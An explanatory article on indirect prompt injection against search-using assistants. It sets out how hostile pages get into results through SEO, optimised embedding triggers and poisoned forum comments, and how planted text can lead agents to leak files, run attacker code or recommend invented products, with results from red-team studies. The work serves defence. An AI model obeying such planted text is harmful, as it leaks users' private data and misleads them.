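# Can a tool-using language model safely read search results from servers its operator does not control?

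## What happens when a language model reads a search result?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its training stops at some date, so companies that build assistants on such models commonly add a search tool, which lets the assistant answer from pages published after that date. The operator, the person or company that builds and runs the application around the model, seldom controls the search engine. The search provider, the company behind the search engine, did not write the pages it ranks. Those pages come from publishers, meaning anyone who can put text on a page that a search may return, from a newspaper to a person who comments on a forum post.

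The security problem is that the publisher's text enters the same input as the instructions the model is meant to follow. A publisher who knows this can write for the model instead of for human readers.

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a Python error. The assistant's operator has given it tools to search, fetch web pages, read the programmer's private files, and send email from the programmer's account. This combination is useful because the fix may depend on a configuration file, and the programmer may want the assistant to email a colleague about it.

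### The loop behind a search

One search by this assistant runs as follows.

1. The model reads its context, meaning all the text in front of it: the operator's instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the programmer's request with the error message. Its output is a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and contains a query.
2. A program outside the model picks out the request and sends the query to the search provider.
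3. The provider's server ranks pages and returns titles, addresses and some text from each page, which may be a snippet or far more.
4. The program adds all of this to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context. It may now write a second query, a request to fetch one of the pages in full, an email, or the answer.

The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. It can act only through a program that executes what it writes. For most tools, that program is the operator's own code, so the operator can inspect a result before passing it to the model. For web search, Anthropic executes the model's requests on its own servers, and the model may search and read results several times before the operator's application receives anything.

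Search results can add a lot of text to the model's context. In the basic version of the tool described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, every result enters the context, and the operator receives the page text only in encrypted form. A sample lookup of Claude Shannon's birth date used 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens, and most of the input was presumably search results. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. The results also stay in the context for later turns of the conversation, so a hostile passage that had no effect on the first reading could still affect the model later. In newer versions, the model can write code that filters the results for relevance before they enter the context. This reduces the amount of text, but what remains still comes from servers the operator does not control.

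A page fetcher brings in more text, while the programmer's request might be only fifty tokens long. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page, the kind a Python question leads to, at about 25,000.

### One stream of tokens

Software usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. Before the model runs, the software flattens that list into what *Chat templates*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used library of models, calls "just a sequence of tokens". The roles remain only as special tokens that the software inserts to mark where one speaker stops and another begins.

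Those markers are conventions. Hugging Face compares two chat models that developers tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of instruction marks around the user's words, and the other uses a label before each speaker's turn. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Neither format had any meaning for the base model, and each chat model learned its own by training on thousands of conversations in that format.

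OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format of its gpt-oss models, includes an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. When the model is ready to reply, its input is a single string containing the system message, the developer's instruction to use a friendly tone, the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's earlier reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the function's result (sunny, 20 degrees). The result sits between the same sort of markers as the instruction about tone. If the weather service had returned instructions instead, they would have appeared in the same place as the result.

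Developers intend the markers to carry rank. The harmony guide orders them from system down through developer, user and assistant to tool. OpenAI (2025) is stricter in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. It gives tool output "No Authority", so the model should ignore any instruction inside it unless someone of higher rank has delegated authority to that output. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the spec. Models learn the ranking through training on tasks that teach them to weigh instructions by how far they should trust the source. When this training fails, according to OpenAI, the model treats an untrusted instruction as authoritative. A role marker changes which next token is likely, as every other token in the context does, but it triggers no check like the one an operating system makes on every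 memory access to keep one program out of another's memory.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly role markers affect the internal activations of four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify, from the activations, which markers surrounded a given token. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside tool markers, as if the text had come from a web page. The classifier still assigned the text to the user role with an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and to the tool role with at most 20 percent. The models' activations therefore reflected the text's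 resemblance to a user's writing more than the markers around it.

This is good evidence that the boundary is weak inside those models, but weaker evidence about what a model will do, since a model may represent a command as the user's and still refuse it. In the same paper, a plain command planted on a web page led an agent to upload a file of secrets in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance to models having learned what familiar attacks look like. To support this explanation, they varied the framing of the planted command in 1,000 further attempts. The success rate rose from 2 percent for the framings the classifier rated least like user text to 70 percent for those it rated most like user text. They have not yet run the classifier on models above 120 billion parameters.

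### Why the database cure does not carry over

Programmers have faced a similar problem, called SQL injection, on websites that query their databases in the language SQL. Careless websites build each query by pasting a visitor's input into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a name field can change what the query does, and perhaps read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application first sends the database a template with blanks in it. The database compiles the template, which fixes the operation it will perform, before the application supplies values for the blanks. The database then treats anything the visitor typed as a value, not a command.

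David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model has no stage at which anyone could fix the operation before the data arrives. He writes that a model only ever predicts the next token from the text so far, and that the usual remedies try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not contain one. Judging by present designs, he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls the model "inherently confusable".

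The task itself also makes the problem harder. A database can treat everything in a name field as data, but the programmer's assistant searches the web for advice, which can include instructions it should follow. A good forum answer to a Python error may be "upgrade this package, then delete the cached files", and the programmer wants the assistant to act on it. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from data would still have to work out which of a stranger's instructions are relevant to the task.

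### Indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. It was first used for attacks in which a user tried to persuade a chatbot to ignore its operator's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later read on someone else's behalf, so that the model acts for the attacker.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of attacks that use planted text. Their main point was that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions, so that processing a retrieved page resembles running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. Bing Chat was Microsoft's search chatbot and then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one case it could read the open page from a browser sidebar, and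 text invisible to the human visitor influenced it. An attacker could place text on a public page for a search to find, email it to an assistant that reads mail, or trick users into pasting it in themselves. A short planted passage could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

The demonstrations were qualitative, on systems of early 2023. They established that the attack was possible and gave no rate at which it succeeds.

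Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats into six classes: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. Leaving aside the last, in which the assistant merely stops being useful, an assistant that searches can do its user harm in three ways: it can take an action the attacker chose, pass private data to the attacker, or give a false answer. Suppose a publisher has left a comment under a forum thread about the programmer's exact error, and the thread appears in the results. (The publisher may have helped it up the ranking, a practice known as SEO poisoning.)

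If the comment asks any assistant reading it to send a message from the programmer's account or delete a folder, and the model's next output is that tool call, the result is a hijacked action. The program that executes tool calls cannot determine what prompted them. OpenAI lists sending an email and deleting a file among side effects that can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

Data leaks if the comment contains an instruction to open a private file, such as one that holds passwords, and send out its contents. Email is the obvious channel, but the fetcher can also send data, because a request for a web page delivers anything written into the address to the server that hosts the page. Anthropic warns that website publishers may keep the data in such an address. Search queries also leave the operator's control, since they go to the search provider. Meanwhile, the programmer may receive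 a correct fix for the Python error and not notice the leak.

An attacker can cause harm with a false answer even if the model's only tool is search. The comment might recommend a package that the attacker wrote, or a setting that switches off a security check, and the programmer does the damage by following the advice. The attacker can instruct the model to favour the recommendation, and Greshake and colleagues found that a model given such instructions might even run further searches for supporting evidence. The attacker can also leave out the instruction and write a plausible but wrong forum answer, which is data-only manipulation. Removing the email tool does not prevent this harm, and an operator who checks every forum answer for accuracy may still miss a request to open a file.

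### What "safe" can mean

Whether such an assistant is safe therefore depends on which harm and which attacker we consider. Someone who can only post comments controls a few lines on another person's page, while a website's owner controls whole pages. The search provider, or an intruder on its servers, could write every result the model receives, and a defence that works against a commenter may be useless against an attacker with that much control.

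The third thing to settle is how often failure is tolerable. The chance of harm per search is the exposure rate, which is the share of searches in which hostile content reaches the context, multiplied by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal once the model has read the text. If the exposure rate were one in 10,000 and the success rate 1 percent (both figures are invented), the chance of harm would be one in a million per search. A programmer whose assistant runs ten searches a day would face a risk of about 0.4 percent a year. An operator whose customers together run a million searches a day should expect one victim a day. This arithmetic assumes that hostile pages turn up at random. An attacker who writes a page for the error messages a chosen target is likely to search for will push the exposure rate far above the average.

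Wrong answers are easier to tolerate than leaked data. People already live with some wrong answers from ordinary web search, and a programmer can test a proposed fix before relying on it, but nobody can recall a password file once it has been sent out. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the risk remaining after mitigation may be a poor use for a language model. Anthropic warns that using its page fetcher where the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data risks exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. It advises operators to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive. The programmer's assistant meets neither condition, because it reads forum threads and private files in the same context.

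## Can the output of every tool be poisoned?

A forum thread is only one kind of text that a tool can bring into the context. *Poison everywhere*, a blog post from the security company CyberArk, is subtitled "No output from your MCP server is safe". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Taken literally, the subtitle covers a calculator as well as a search engine.

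1. A tool's output enters the model's context.
2. An outsider, meaning anyone other than the operator and the user, can influence that output.
3. The model cannot reliably disregard instructions or falsehoods in its context.
4. The model's later output matters to someone, because a program executes it or a person relies on it.
5. Therefore an outsider can cause harm through the tool.

In an early version of this argument, Greshake and colleagues said that planted text could arrive in code from public repositories, in documentation files that an offline model retrieves, and in the output of a program that the model runs, as well as in web pages and emails.

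Premise 1 describes tool use as most applications implement it, and premise 4 is true of any useful assistant. In premise 2, "influence" covers everything from writing a whole page to shifting a temperature reading by one degree, but the conclusion follows only if the outsider has enough influence to put something harmful in the output.

Premise 3 contains two claims of different strength. Experiments can test whether a model can learn to disregard planted instructions, and some familiar attacks already fail most of the time. Disregarding falsehoods is harder, because the model would have to know which statements on a page are false, and it usually searches because it does not know the answer. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on assistants that run many searches and write a report with citations. It points out that the core task of these assistants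 is to draw conclusions from data, so an attacker can succeed without planting any instruction.

### Where each remedy breaks the argument

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and each proposed remedy is meant to make one of them false. Filtering out suspicious pages targets premise 1, because a discarded page never enters the context. Isolation also targets premise 1, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. An operator who restricts a tool to sources that strangers cannot edit targets premise 2, and a developer who trains the model to ignore planted instructions targets premise 3.

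Limiting the tools and reviewing each call target premise 4, because a misled model does less damage if no program will carry out the most harmful things it writes. Neither makes the model harder to mislead. Information-flow control, which labels data by origin and uses the labels to determine which actions the data may influence, also targets premise 4.

Making one premise false would be enough, provided the remedy did so for hijacked actions, leaked data and false answers alike. Luo and colleagues list the assumption behind each class of defence, and the assumptions show why this is difficult:

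- Training a model to separate instructions from data assumes that the attack contains an instruction, so data-only manipulation gets through.
- Detectors assume that hostile text looks abnormal.
- Scoring sources by authority assumes that reputable sites are hard to tamper with, which is untrue of a reputable forum where anyone can comment.
- Methods that combine the evidence from several pages assume that most of those pages are honest.
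- Controls on privileges and information flow assume that a program can fix the sequence of actions before the model reads the data.

The last assumption suits an assistant with a fixed job but fits research poorly, because a researcher's next query depends on what the previous page contained. Luo and colleagues conclude that such controls can protect an action like sending a report, but not the direction of the research.

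### Who can influence what a tool returns

The claim that every tool's output can be poisoned depends on premise 2. We can test it by asking who can influence what each tool returns.

| Tool | Who can influence its output | What they can plant |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator in the operator's own code | Nobody outside, except by influencing the numbers the model enters | At most the right answer to the wrong sum |
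| Database that only the operator writes to | Staff, or an intruder | Anything the fields will hold |
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address and gets past the spam filter | Whole messages, sent to a chosen target |
| Web search | Publishers, advertisers and the search provider | Snippets or whole pages |
| Third-party tool server | Its owner, an intruder, and anyone whose content it passes on | Results, and the description of the tool |

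The calculator is an exception to the claim that every tool's output can be poisoned. A hostile comment might persuade the model to add up the wrong figures, but the calculator's answer will contain nothing that the attacker wrote. A general Python interpreter, however, can run a program that prints any text. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker could get encrypted instructions past the filters, then have the model run a program that outputs the decrypted instructions for it to follow.

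The database is safe from outsiders only as long as it matches its description. If it has a column for customers' names, product reviews or prices copied from the web, it contains text from outsiders. The model can also contaminate a store that it writes to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. The survey also reports an attack called MINJA that inserted text into an agent's memory through queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2 percent.

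A mailbox is more exposed than a search engine in one respect, because an attacker can send text straight to a chosen victim instead of waiting for a search to find it. Calendars have the same weakness, since a stranger can often send an invitation. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) cite a demonstration in which researchers put hostile text in the description of a Google Calendar event, and an agent with a calendar tool and a tool for running code acted on it.

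The protocol lets a server attach an "openWorldHint" to a tool to declare whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties or with a closed domain. If the label is missing, the application that uses the tool should assume an open world. So not every tool's output can be poisoned, but it is sensible to assume by default that it can.

The labels do not establish who can influence a tool. The Model Context Protocol reference for C# programmers gives web search as an example of an open domain and memory access as an example of a closed one, but Chu's case shows that memory stays closed only if nothing from the web is written to it. "Outside" can also mean beyond one machine or beyond a company's network, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted text. Many servers provide no labels, and a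 malicious server can provide false ones. A working group plans to discuss whether to label individual responses too, which would help when a tool returns the operator's own text on one call and a stranger's on the next.

### A number instead of a page

An operator can limit where premise 2 applies by restricting the form of a tool's output. Suppose the programmer's assistant has a tool that looks up the newest version of a package and returns three whole numbers, such as 2, 31 and 0. A program outside the model checks that each number is between 0 and 999 and rejects any other output. Whoever controls the server behind the tool can still choose among a billion answers, or about 30 bits of information, but can't send a sentence instructing the model to open a password file.

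The answer may still be false. The server could return the number of an old release with a known security hole, and the programmer might install it. If the operator has told the assistant to email the whole team whenever a new version appears, the server's owner can decide when that email goes out. But the owner can trigger only actions the operator has already tied to the number, so the restriction protects much better against leaks and hijacked actions than against false answers.

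Restricting the form of a tool's output works only if the operator's own program enforces the restriction, because a server can state one form and send another. The limits must also be tight. A field that accepts any string will accept a full page of text, and an integer of unlimited length can encode a sentence, which a capable model might decode.

Even if an operator can guarantee that someone else's tool returns only a number, they still have to worry about the tool's description and about what the model sends it. The software developer Simon Willison describes a malicious tool called "add" that takes two integers and a piece of text called "sidenote", and returns the sum of the integers. The tool's description tells the model to read a private file and put the contents in "sidenote". The tool's code sends that text to an outside server and then returns the correct sum, so inspecting the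 result would reveal nothing wrong.

### Control of the server and control of the content

Running the search engine oneself does not make premise 2 false, because the index still consists of pages that strangers wrote, including the one with the hostile comment under the programmer's forum thread. Owning the index does let the operator know that no search provider has inserted a result and that no outside company keeps a log of the queries.

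OpenAI offers organisations a version of this arrangement. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT search OpenAI's own index and stored copies of pages instead of the live web. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the chance that queries reach an outside search provider, and warns that the stored pages can still contain inaccurate information or malicious instructions. The customer still relies on OpenAI to run the index, but OpenAI already handles the conversation, so the customer has one fewer company to trust.

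Stored pages also block one route for leaks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional security setting that restricts browsing to stored copies, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. A planted instruction then cannot use the page fetcher to send a password to the attacker's website. The setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that an instruction planted in a stored page can still affect the model's behaviour or make its answer wrong. OpenAI does not promise that leaks are impossible, since connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may leave other routes open.

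The drawback is that some pages are missing and others are out of date, and OpenAI doesn't commit to when it will refresh a particular address. An outdated copy could help security if it was made before the attacker commented, or hurt it if it preserves the comment after the forum has deleted it.

A company that searches only its own documentation through a hosted search service controls every page but not the server. Strangers cannot plant anything in its documents, but the company has to trust the service not to insert results or misuse the queries.

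A trustworthy server can also deliver untrustworthy text. GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs an MCP server, and many of the server's tools return text the public has written on GitHub. In *Add open world hints for tools*, a proposed change to that server, omgitsads argues that tools returning user-generated content should carry the open-world label so that applications can warn users and ask for approval. The proposal bases the label on who writes the content, regardless of who runs the server.

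### From the commenter to the search provider

Luo and colleagues sort attackers by what they control and count how many of the 34 studies in their survey considered each level of control. Two studies considered two levels, so the counts add up to 36.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: there is no attacker, and the assistant fails by itself, for instance by inventing a reference | 1 |
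| C1 | Publish pages of their own | 23 |
| C2 | Edit pages that belong to others, for instance by commenting | 3 |
| C3 | Put entries into the search results, through advertisements, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool | 2 |
| C4 | Send requests to the assistant as a user | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the assistant's queries or network traffic | 2 |
| C6 | Control a supplier, such as a search API (the interface a program uses to query a search engine), a crawler, a tool server or a sub-agent | 0 |

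The levels are not strictly ordered by strength, although Luo and colleagues present them as running from weakest to strongest. Someone who watches queries at C5 can learn what a programmer is working on but cannot plant text, which a commenter at C2 can do without seeing any queries. The owner of a search API can both see queries and plant text.

Running its own index gives an operator little protection against attackers who publish pages or edit other people's. Such attackers appear in 26 of the 34 studies, and they can still reach an index that the operator owns. The operator would no longer be exposed to an outside provider that watches queries or alters results. However, these counts reflect what researchers have studied and don't measure how often each attack occurs.

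None of the 34 studies examined C6, the attacker that matters most when the operator does not control the server. The boundary between C3 and C6 is unclear, because Luo and colleagues place malicious search tools at C3 and search APIs at C6. Both C3 studies let the attacker add to the results. Dong and colleagues inserted a single unreliable website among real results. Li and colleagues found that agents that cross-check their sources often dilute the influence of a single planted page, and that attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every query.

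A hostile search provider could go further by replacing every result, tailoring the replacements to each query, and returning genuine results to anyone who repeats the search to check. No study in the survey measured how well an assistant would withstand this. Luo and colleagues suggest research into fetching the same material by several routes and comparing the copies, but they have not tested this approach.

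There is research on tool servers in general, and Chu counts seven peer-reviewed papers on the security of MCP. The survey largely omits this research because it covers only work on systems that search the web for themselves. It also excludes vendors' blogs. Existing work still lacks a measurement for search, where the supplier sees every question and provides all the evidence.

### What the argument does not establish

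The conclusion is that an outsider can cause harm, with no estimate of how often. It holds whether an attack succeeds on every attempt or once in a million searches, because "cannot reliably disregard" in premise 3 is true in both cases. The argument also doesn't show that the weakness is permanent. Some researchers think agents may always remain susceptible, but that claim needs separate evidence.

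The kind of harm depends on what else the assistant can do. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol consider a tool for searching email neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Following Willison, they say the danger of data theft comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Users often mix tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be judged from a single tool.

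One objection is that the argument applies almost unchanged to people, yet few would conclude that people should stop reading the web. Strangers write much of what a person reads, nobody spots every lie, and the reader's decisions matter to someone. A reply has to compare how often people and language models are misled and how much damage follows. People do fall for phishing, but a programmer who finds a comment asking for the password file will rarely send the file. An assistant may read far more pages than the programmer does, with an email tool available and nobody watching. Whether it is also easier to fool has to be measured.

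Such measurements are scarcest for the products that people use. Luo and colleagues found no study that planted hostile pages and tracked their effect on the final report of a commercial deep research product, partly because a test on the live web could mislead real users. They ran their own experiment on an invented set of pages, which they say shows that such an attack is feasible but does not establish a success rate for real systems.

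## How does a hostile page get into the results?

An attacker who wants to reach the programmer's assistant has to write the page before the search, usually without knowing what the programmer will ask. The model may not search for the programmer's own words anyway. *HackedGPT*, a research report by the security company Tenable, found that OpenAI's ChatGPT may send several queries for one question or reword the question to get better results. When it can, ChatGPT then answers from the search snippets without opening any page. Hostile text therefore has to rank well for a query the attacker has never seen, and may also have to fit into a snippet.

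### The retrieval barrier

Much of the research on planted instructions does not examine how the hostile text gets into the results. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that earlier tests put the hostile text in the newest email and had the user ask about the newest email. To test ordinary queries, they added one hostile text to each of 11 standard document collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They ran 100 queries per collection, and the text never ranked in the top five.

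The hostile text in this test was a bare command to answer "Yes" to any question. It had no subject in common with the queries, so its failure is not very surprising. A page on the right topic with a command buried in it should do better. But the test does show that an attacker needs some text to get a page into the results and some to do the damage. Chang and colleagues call the first the trigger fragment and the second the attack fragment.

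They studied retrieval by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let E(q) be the list for the query q, and E(x + a) the list for a trigger x followed by an attack text a. The hostile text enters the top five when

sim(E(q), E(x + a)) > s₅

where sim is a similarity score between −1 and 1, and s₅ is the score of the fifth-best honest document. The attacker can't see s₅ but can raise the left-hand side. Chang and colleagues did this with a program that tries many short strings of tokens, keeps the ones that score best, and draws the next batch to resemble them. It needs only the public interface of the embedding model. On seven of the collections, a trigger of five to ten tokens put the hostile text in the top five for nearly every query. With OpenAI's embedding model, the cost was about 21 cents per target query.

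The attack's success depended on how closely the honest documents already matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On the largest collection, the fifth-best honest document scored about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A hostile page can therefore get into the results more easily for an obscure topic than for a well-covered one. This puts the programmer at greater risk, because few pages match an exact error message, and the model will probably search for the message word for word.

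Rewording the query gave little protection. It reduced the attack's success by less than 10 percent on most collections, and an attacker who optimised for several wordings at once recovered that loss. Chang and colleagues also tested an email assistant that rewrote the user's question before searching the mailbox. In one task, a hostile email containing a copy of the user's question reached the top five results 56 percent of the time, while one containing a ten-token trigger reached them every time.

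In tests, a single hostile email caused a system of cooperating GPT-4o agents to send out the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) in up to 80 percent of runs. When one GPT-4o agent did all the work, it ran the attacker's code in only 2 to 4 percent of runs.

These attackers knew the questions in advance and could usually query the same embedding model that the retrieval system used, two advantages a stranger on the web would lack. When they tuned a trigger on a small open model instead, it reached the top five in only about 10 percent of attempts against OpenAI's model. A web search provider can also weigh links and a publisher's reputation. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results. The near-perfect rates they reported apply best to a mailbox or a company's document store, and do not measure exposure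 in web search.

### A new page on a narrow topic

The obvious way to get a hostile page into results on the open web is to publish it and promote it. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) describes this attack on ChatGPT's search, which relied partly on Microsoft's Bing. The attacker builds a site around a question the target is likely to ask, gets Bing to index it, and uses search engine optimisation to raise its rank.

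Tenable's researchers avoided competing with other pages by choosing a subject that nobody else had written about. They put jokes about their own team on a site called llmninjas.com and asked ChatGPT about the LLM Ninjas team, and ChatGPT used the site as a source. They then planted an instruction on the site. Once OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, had picked up the change, ChatGPT's answer contained a phrase specified in the instruction, although the user had only asked a question.

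The demonstration includes no success rate, and the question nearly named the site. It shows that text from a stranger's new website can enter the index and then appear in an answer, but not that such a site could outrank established pages on a popular subject. An attacker targeting a particular victim may not need a popular subject. Tenable objects that AI companies choose which sources to trust partly by SEO scores, "which are not security boundaries".

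Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when the advisory came out in March 2025. By November 2025 the two companies had fixed some of the flaws Tenable had found, but the search demonstration also worked on ChatGPT 5. The component that read the hostile page could not access the user's stored memories, so this route by itself produced only a manipulated answer. Tenable had to combine it with other flaws to leak private data.

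A model that writes its own queries can also give an attacker more chances to get a page into the results. Luo and colleagues describe an attack called KidnapRAG, which uses three kinds of document. The first turns up in the model's initial search, the second leads the model to change its query, and the third supplies the attacker's evidence when the model runs the changed query. The third document need not be relevant to the user's question.

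### Screening out promoted pages

If promoting a page in search results leaves traces, an operator could look for them and filter out the page before the model reads it. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter in *SearchInject*, using 300 queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts. For each query, they built four hostile pages, each promoted in a different way and containing an instruction unrelated to the query.

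The filter gives every candidate page a risk score based on three measurements: the page's relevance to the query (r), signs of search abuse such as repeated keywords (a), and the likelihood that the text contains an instruction (i). A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a score between 0 and 1, combines r, a, i and the products ar and ir. The products let a and i count for more or less depending on the page's relevance. If the score exceeds about 0.974, the filter quarantines the page, withholding it from the model and moving the next acceptable candidate up. The filter can draw on the first 100 results to fill the ten places.

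Zhou and colleagues set the threshold on separate queries so that the filter would wrongly quarantine at most 0.5 percent of honest candidates, and kept it fixed during the test. With BM25, a widely used method that ranks pages by the query words they contain, the share of hostile pages in the top ten fell from 0.94 to 0.16.

| Construction | What the attacker does | In the top ten without the filter | With the filter |
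|---|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing | Repeats the query's main terms in the title and first sentence | 100% | 8.3% |
| Hidden metadata | Puts query terms in indexed fields and leaves the visible text fairly natural | 100% | 12.3% |
| Near duplicate | Copies most of a relevant abstract and appends the instruction | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Doorway page | Opens with a summary written for the query, then gives the instruction | 100% | 23.0% |

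Doorway pages were the hardest to stop under all three ranking methods in the study. The wording of the instruction also mattered. Instructions phrased like ordinary questions about sentiment still reached the top ten half the time under a ranking method that combined BM25 with a measure of related vocabulary.

The filter did little harm to honest searches. Ranking quality under BM25, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.660 to 0.658, and the filter wrongly quarantined about 0.6 percent of honest candidates, slightly above the target. Checking only for search abuse kept out about as many hostile pages but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. Checking only for instructions let 42 percent of hostile pages through.

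A sixfold drop in exposure with so little downside would be valuable if it held against a real attacker, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the filter against one who adapts. They fixed the hostile pages in advance and developed the filter using all four constructions. An attacker who knew the rule could rewrite a page until its score fell below the threshold. The corpus was also small and fixed, with no links or publisher reputations, and the attacker knew which query to write for. The figure of 0.94 was therefore measured without the obstacle that stopped Chang's bare command.

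The study can't show that lower exposure prevented any harm either. In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues took 104 cases in which the hostile page ranked in the top five and gave the results to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed the page in 83 cases, but even without the filter, they could not confirm that either model carried out a planted instruction.

### A few words on a page that already ranks

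An attacker can add text to a page that searches already return instead of promoting a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) call this Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP) in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They observed that a research agent may send dozens of different queries about a topic and keep getting the same few pages. If one of these is a Reddit thread, a single comment can reach people who ask quite different questions.

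In one study, three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, researched 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. All three used Google results and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Between 17 and 23 percent of the URLs they retrieved belonged to platforms where users write the content, mostly Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

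For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues chose the user-written page that came up most often and wrote roughly 13 words recommending a product or business that does not exist. Their software intercepted the search results and, whenever Google returned that page, added the words to its snippet without posting them online. If Google did not return the page, the attack had no effect.

| With one edited page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
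|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the added words reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Reports that named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, counting only runs in which the words reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

A figure from the last row is often misreported. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents cited the attacker's content in 38 to 51 percent of reports, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The detailed results show that this range is the share of reports that named the product, counting only runs in which the attacker's words reached the agent. Across all runs, 34 to 61 percent of reports cited the edited page and 22 to 37 percent named the product.

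Low exposure limited the attack more than the agents' rejection of false content did. Co-STORM put every snippet it received into its store of evidence, so its first two figures are identical. Editing three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure to between 66 and 88 percent. The topic also mattered. Once exposed, the agents named an invented alternative to a roadside assistance company in 45 to 100 percent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30 percent. On the two topics about supplements, the agents retrieved so few recurring user-written pages that the attack rarely reached them.

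Thirteen words added to a snippet that normally has 25 make up about a third of the resulting text, and a real search engine might not choose a new comment for its snippet. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the agents received full Reddit threads, with about 130 hostile words at the end that made up at most 4 percent of the text retrieved. With three edited threads per topic, the agents still named the product in 30 to 53 percent of the runs in which they received those words, and in 18 to 31 percent of all runs.

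After an early version of the work became public, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already attempting such attacks there, and changed how they moderated it. Zhang and colleagues responded by testing Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in similar communities. It recommended an invented compound in 10 percent of its reports. The questions were more varied than in the main experiment, and the hostile words reached the agent in only 21.5 percent of runs.

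These exposure figures are for topics an attacker has chosen and pages the attacker has already edited, so they can't be used as the exposure rate for an average search. Each run also involves several searches, which gives the edited page several chances to appear. Zhang and colleagues picked their target pages from records of the agents' own searches. An attacker can make such records by running an open-source agent, but would have to guess more when the target is a commercial product. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long a hostile comment would survive moderation, or how soon a search engine would index it. The agents used a small model from 2024, and a newer model may be harder to persuade.

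None of the studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, tested the full attack on a commercial product. Zhang and colleagues could only count the sources that commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 percent of its citations from user-written pages, and OpenAI Deep Research took 0.4 percent (three citations). OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although it could also have read user-written pages that it didn't cite.

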